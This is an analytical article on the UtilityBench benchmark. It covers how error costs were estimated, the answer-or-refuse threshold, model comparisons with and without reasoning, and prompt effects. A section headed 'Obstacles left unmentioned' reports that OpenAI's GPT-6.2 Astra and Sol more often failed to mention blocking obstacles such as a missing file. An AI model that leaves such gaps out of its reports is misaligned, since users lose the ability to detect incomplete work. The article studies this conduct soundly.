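Lei and colleagues estimated *L* using best-worst scaling. For each of 18,750 groups of four questions, AI judges picked the question where a wrong answer would do the most harm and the one where it would do the least. Two models judged each group, a third joined if they disagreed, and two costlier models could join if there was still no majority. Lei and colleagues then fitted a Bradley–Terry model, a standard statistical method for turning comparisons into one scale. They fixed the median *L* at 2, citing research in which people weighed losses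 of money about twice as heavily as gains. The values of *L* run from 0.07 to 105, with a mean of 5.1.

As a check, 25 master's and doctoral students made the same kind of comparison for 1,500 of the questions. The rank correlation between the two orderings was 0.71, where 1 is perfect agreement. The agreement also held within individual datasets, so it wasn't only because everyone ranked medical questions above trivia.

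This supports the order of the costs but not their size. In the choice experiments on cancer screening, people said how much they would give up to avoid an error, whereas in best-worst scaling judges only pick which error is worse. In a Bradley–Terry model, if one question's cost is nine times another's, judges would pick it as the worse one to get wrong in nine out of ten comparisons. If judges nearly always agreed that a wrong bus time was worse than a wrong film title, the model would give the bus time a far higher cost, even though neither mistake matters much. The median of 2 is also an assumption, and every other cost scales with it.

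### When a model should answer

On an answerable question, answering is worth *p* − (1 − *p*)*L* on average and refusing is worth −*C*. The model should therefore answer when

*p* ≥ (*L* − *C*) / (1 + *L*)

If refusing costs nothing, the threshold is *L* / (1 + *L*) and *L* is the ordinary error weight. If refusing has a cost, a correct answer gains 1 + *C* over a refusal and a wrong one loses only *L* − *C*, so the error weight is

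*w* = (*L* − *C*) / (1 + *C*)

| Cost of a wrong answer, *L* | Threshold when *C* = 2 | Error weight, *w* |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (median) | 0% | 0 |
| 5.1 (mean) | 51% | 1.0 |
| 20 | 86% | 6 |
| 105 (highest) | 97% | 34 |

A refusal penalty of 2 is thus a strong assumption. On the half of the questions where the penalty for a mistake is 2 or less, a model that knew a question was answerable should always guess, because the penalty for refusing would be at least as large.

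However, the model doesn't have that information. Suppose it estimates a 50% chance that a question with the median penalty is answerable. Even if it were certain to answer correctly when the question is answerable, its expected score for answering would be 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 2 = −0.5, the same as for refusing (0.5 × (−2) + 0.5 × 1). If there is any chance that its answer is wrong, it should refuse. Much of the score therefore depends on recognising the questions that have no answer.

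Rankings changed little when Lei and colleagues varied the refusal penalty from 0.5 to 4. They began to shift noticeably at 8. At 16 and above, they were very different, and the high penalties favoured models that tried more questions.

### More correct answers and a lower score

The benchmark's main measure, UtilityAUC, starts with every response replaced by a refusal. It then restores the model's responses one at a time, from highest confidence score to lowest, averages the utility across the steps, and rescales the result so that the worst possible system gets 0 and the best gets 1. In the main comparison of 20 models, Lei and colleagues switched off extended reasoning and used a confidence score based only on whether the model had answered or refused.

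GPT-5.6 Sol answered 75.0% of the answerable questions correctly, the highest rate of all 20 models, compared with 60.8% for the older GPT-5. But GPT-5.6 Sol's UtilityAUC was slightly lower, at 0.730 compared with 0.735 for GPT-5. Turning on reasoning in MiMo V2.5 raised its accuracy on answerable questions by 13.2 points but lowered its UtilityAUC by 0.057.

| Per 1,000 questions | GPT-5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | MiMo V2.5 | MiMo V2.5 with reasoning |
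|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answerable, correct | 304 | 375 | 302 | 368 |
| Answerable, wrong | 126 | 112 | 107 | 109 |
| Answerable, refused | 70 | 13 | 91 | 23 |
| Unanswerable, refused | 398 | 312 | 410 | 288 |
| Unanswerable, answered | 102 | 188 | 90 | 212 |
| UtilityAUC | 0.735 | 0.730 | 0.748 | 0.691 |

On answerable questions, Sol made fewer mistakes than GPT-5, and MiMo made about as many with reasoning as without. The extra errors came from questions that had no answer. Sol answered 86 more of these than GPT-5 did, and MiMo answered 122 more with reasoning than without.

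Half of UtilityBench is unanswerable, which is probably far more than most assistants face. If the share were 10% and the models behaved the same way on each kind of question, Sol would give 675 correct answers per 1,000 questions to GPT-5's 547, and 239 wrong ones to GPT-5's 246. Sol would then be better however much harm a mistake did, provided mistakes did the same harm on average for both models. Reasoning would also make MiMo more useful overall unless a mistake did more than about 12 times as much harm as a correct answer did good. The share of unanswerable questions matters here as prevalence does for a medical test, so the benchmark's result for GPT-5 and Sol doesn't carry over to users who rarely ask such questions.

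Reasoning does not always lower the score. It raised UtilityAUC by about 0.03 for GPT-5.6 Luna at each of three settings and changed it by 0.002 or less for DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3.7 Plus. With reasoning, all three models got more answerable questions right but refused fewer unanswerable ones.

The wording of the prompt mattered more than the choice between GPT-5 and Sol. Lei and colleagues tested four models with and without a short hint that refusing was allowed. The hint raised UtilityAUC by 0.07 to 0.13, at least 14 times the gap between GPT-5 and Sol. An instruction to consider the risk of each question before answering raised the score by at least 0.10 for two of the models and hardly at all for the other two. A company that sees too many confident mistakes might therefore try changing the instructions before going back to an older model.

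### Obstacles left unmentioned

An agent can fail to give a warning without stating anything false. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reports that the two new models took fewer improper actions than GPT-6 Astra in simulated workplace tasks. But in two tests, they more often failed to mention obstacles that blocked their work, such as a missing file. They did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most of OpenAI's other alignment tests.

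Like a refusal, mentioning the missing file would tell the user where the work is incomplete. Without that note, the user has less reason to look and may miss a gap that would have taken a minute to fix. So a rise in omissions probably makes errors harder to detect, even if the agent makes no more of them. But the tests did not include users, so they don't show how many of these gaps people would have found. OpenAI says the instructions it added to Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduce the omissions.

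### Obvious and convincing errors cost the same

None of these scores depends on the false-positive rate *f*. In the running example, the more accurate new model would score higher at every penalty, even though the old one is better when raters check the answers and the error weight is above 1.5. A benchmark applies the full penalty to a wrong answer even if a user would spot it at once, so a model doesn't score higher for making its mistakes obvious.

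UtilityBench sets a separate penalty for each question, but a clumsy wrong answer loses as much as a polished one to the same question. Its judges assumed that an ordinary adult relies on the wrong answer. Lei and colleagues acknowledge that the real harm also depends on whether someone corrects the error in time.

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025), the benchmark's launch announcement, argues that a model should never make up facts, but that in other work, such as coding a new feature, an attempt that might fail can still be useful. One reason is presumably that running code often reveals its errors, while an invented date looks just like a real one.

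When users check answers, the penalty at which two models swap ranks can be far from the benchmark's figure. In the table row where Gemini is right on 50% of questions, Fable and Gemini swap ranks at a penalty of 2.9. If users caught two thirds of each model's wrong answers and rejected no correct ones, that penalty would be 8.7. If they caught two thirds of Gemini's errors but only one third of Fable's, it would be about 4. Someone who sets the penalty at 6 should choose Fable in the first case and Gemini in the second, although the benchmark scores would be identical.

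These benchmarks work best where people don't check answers, as when someone asks a chatbot for a fact and moves on. Every wrong answer is then an undetected error, and the score is the net benefit at the benchmark's penalty. When people do check, the share of wrong answers is still an upper limit on the share of undetected errors. This limit is lower than 1 − *a* if the model refuses some questions.
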